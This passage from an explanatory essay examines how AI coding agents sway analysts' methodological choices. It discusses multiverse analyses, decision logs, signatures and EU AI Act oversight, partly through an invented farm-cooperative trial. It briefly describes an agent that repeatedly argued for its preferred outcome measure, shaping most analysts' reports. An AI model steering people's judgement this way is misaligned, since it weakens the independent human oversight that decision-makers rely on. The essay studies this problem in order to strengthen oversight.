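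An analyst who saw this would know to ask the board what it means by "productive". The answer depends on the members' priorities, so the analyst can't get it from the multiverse. Counting estimates doesn't help either. If nine of sixteen had favoured a roll-out, that would reflect which options the analyst listed, and adding a third measure of productivity could change the majority without any new evidence about the farms.

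Averaging the sixteen estimates would be a mistake for a similar reason. The two comparison methods estimate the same effect in different ways, but yield per hectare and yield per unit of cost are different quantities, as are the effects on enrolled farms and on all farms, so the board couldn't use the average to answer any question it would ask.

The method also depends on somebody noticing the choices. If the agent draws up the list, it can leave out an option as easily as it can in conversation. The number of estimates also grows quickly, since ten two-way choices give 1,024. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) notes that too many alternatives, or poorly justified ones, can hide a real effect. It adds that AI-made multiverses could make it easier for a researcher to produce many results and report only a convenient one.

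### What people do when they see the alternatives

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested whether seeing several analyses makes people rely less on any one of them. They recruited 48 novice analysts who knew some statistics and gave each two questions, one about whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs and one about fights between capuchin monkeys. Human experts had specified nine defensible analyses of each question, and an AI agent had run them. The results ranged from positive to negative.

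Participants stated their beliefs before and after seeing the agent's results. For one question they saw a single analysis, and for the other they saw three or all nine, in a grid showing the choices behind each result. Seeing several analyses reduced the weight they gave an extreme result by about 28 percentage points, on a scale similar to the one for weight on advice. Their final beliefs were also closer to the middle of the nine results.

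These figures probably exaggerate the benefit in ordinary work. When participants saw only one analysis, it was always the lowest or the highest of the nine, and an agent's usual choice will often be less extreme. The agent also did not try to persuade anyone, so it is unclear how well the grid would counter the influence of an agent like the one in the Greenfields trial, which defended its choice whenever the subject came up.

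Participants spent about 138 seconds longer reviewing each question with the grid, and they found the material harder. Showing nine analyses had little clear benefit over showing three, so a small sample may be enough.

Participants hardly widened the range of answers they considered plausible, even when the results they saw pointed in opposite directions. Some anchored on the middle result, four looked for the one correct analysis, and one picked the result that best matched their own beliefs. If the Greenfields board reacted the same way to the sixteen estimates, it might settle on 3.5% and overlook the question about productivity.

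When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked the 48 participants what they would try next, only six named a specific change to the model or its variables, and another ten said something general, such as trying other models. Telling novices to "consider alternatives" may therefore achieve little unless somebody supplies the alternatives.

One participant liked the grid but wanted the AI to say which combination it recommended. That would show the agent's preference again, next to the information meant to counteract it. The participant correctly pointed out that they could still see the other combinations and disagree. Most Greenfields analysts could not do that without asking.

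In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) tried showing users an agent's decisions while it was still working. Their prototype, Sidecar, is a panel beside the main chat that lists choices the agent has made without instructions. Sixteen people built a web app or generated a video with and without it. With the panel, participants felt they considered more alternatives they wouldn't have thought of, and they noticed gaps in their instructions. They also reported more mental work, partly because some suggestions concerned steps too far ahead. The median rating for considering alternatives was 6.0 with the panel and 4.0 without it, and the median for mental demand was 5.0 with it and 2.5 without, according to Pipeline Mag's AI-written article *Showing Users an Agent's Hidden Decisions Costs Effort* (2026).

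Pipeline Mag also argues that the extra effort itself keeps people's judgement engaged, but neither experiment separates the effect of the effort from that of the information. Participants with the grid may have relied less on the extreme results simply because they could see other results beside them. If so, a clearer display could keep the benefit with less work for people.

Designers also have to decide when an agent should interrupt. In interviews before the Sidecar experiment, one regular user of agents predicted that they would react to a prominent prompt with "don't tell me what to do". An agent that asked for a view on every decision would soon provoke that reaction, and busy users would start clicking through its questions. If the agent ran the combinations first, it could ask only about choices that could change the recommendation. In the invented example, it would ask about the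 outcome and could just note the weighting.

### Disclosure and decision logs

Organisations often rely on authors to disclose whether they used AI. All fifty Greenfields analysts could truthfully have written "I used Claude Code for this analysis", whether they followed the agent on all four choices of method or on none. More detail about tasks wouldn't necessarily help, because "AI assisted with the coding" is also true when the agent chose the outcome measure and then wrote the code for it.

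Asking authors which decisions the AI influenced would be more informative, but it relies on people knowing the answer. The estate agents who denied that listing prices had swayed them would have given sincere but wrong answers.

A decision log avoids some of these problems because people write it as they work. KIberblick suggests recording which alternatives the agent proposed and which ones the analyst examined. For the outcome measure, a useful entry would also give the analyst's view before the agent spoke, the agent's recommendation, the final choice and the estimate under the other option. A board member could then see that the analyst started with yield per unit of cost but switched to yield per hectare after the agent argued for it, and that the switch raised the estimate from 1.8% to 4.8%.

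The entry shows that the analyst changed their mind after hearing from the agent, which no statement about AI use would reveal. It doesn't prove that the change was a mistake, or that the agent caused it, since people sometimes reconsider unprompted. But the board can use the entry to decide what to ask about, and the analyst has to explain the change while it is still fresh in their memory.

A log can also reassure readers too much. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a study of people checking the work of agents that operate a computer, reports that six participants accepted wrong answers because the agent's process looked reasonable. A log full of sensible reasons for yield per hectare could have the same effect on a board. People who already can't read everything their agents write won't read a complete log either, so a short log of the choices that changed the estimate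 would be more useful than a full record of the session.

### What a signature can show

According to KIberblick, Herdagdelen and colleagues warn that organisations treat a signature under a recommendation as evidence of independent judgement, and that this evidence is weakening. The trial supports the warning, because every analyst personally submitted the final report even though the agent's lean had determined most choices of method.

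Approval rates don't measure how carefully people judge, either. The newsletter The AI Architect reports that users approved 93% of the permission requests Claude Code showed them, and attributes this to habit. Habit may well explain much of it, but a careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly every request were harmless. To tell habit from care, somebody would have to include requests that a careful person should refuse. That test wouldn't work for judgement calls, because a careful analyst could approve either option.

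Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help to select job applicants or assess people's credit. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, and stop them. Those people must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying" on the output. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most of these systems. An amending package agreed in 2026 moves it to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

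The Greenfields analysis would probably fall outside Article 14, since advising a cooperative on a farm programme is not one of the listed high-risk uses. The trial still raises a problem for the article's approach. The analysts could override the agent but mostly didn't, and the experiments on warnings suggest that awareness of bias would not have made them do so much more often. "Over-relying" is also hard to apply to a choice where following the agent is never an error. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) defines oversight as supervising agents so that people can recognise their failures, and an agent that argues honestly for yield per hectare has not failed in that sense.

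When police or other users identify somebody with remote biometric technology, the Act generally requires at least two competent people to verify the match separately before anyone acts on it. A cooperative could apply this rule to the one or two choices that decide its recommendation by having a second analyst make them without seeing the agent's advice. If that analyst used the same agent, its default could lead both analysts to the same choice, and the second judgement would add little.

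A signature identifies who must answer for the analysis, which gives that person a reason to check it, but it doesn't show that the judgement was their own. To show that, the signatory would need something more, such as a dated note of their choice and reasons, written before the agent gave its view. KIberblick reports that the researchers want teams to decide in advance which decisions need this kind of judgement and to set aside time for them. The lead analyst at Greenfields might be able to write a note on the outcome measure in ten minutes, if the board had first explained what it wanted the farms to achieve.
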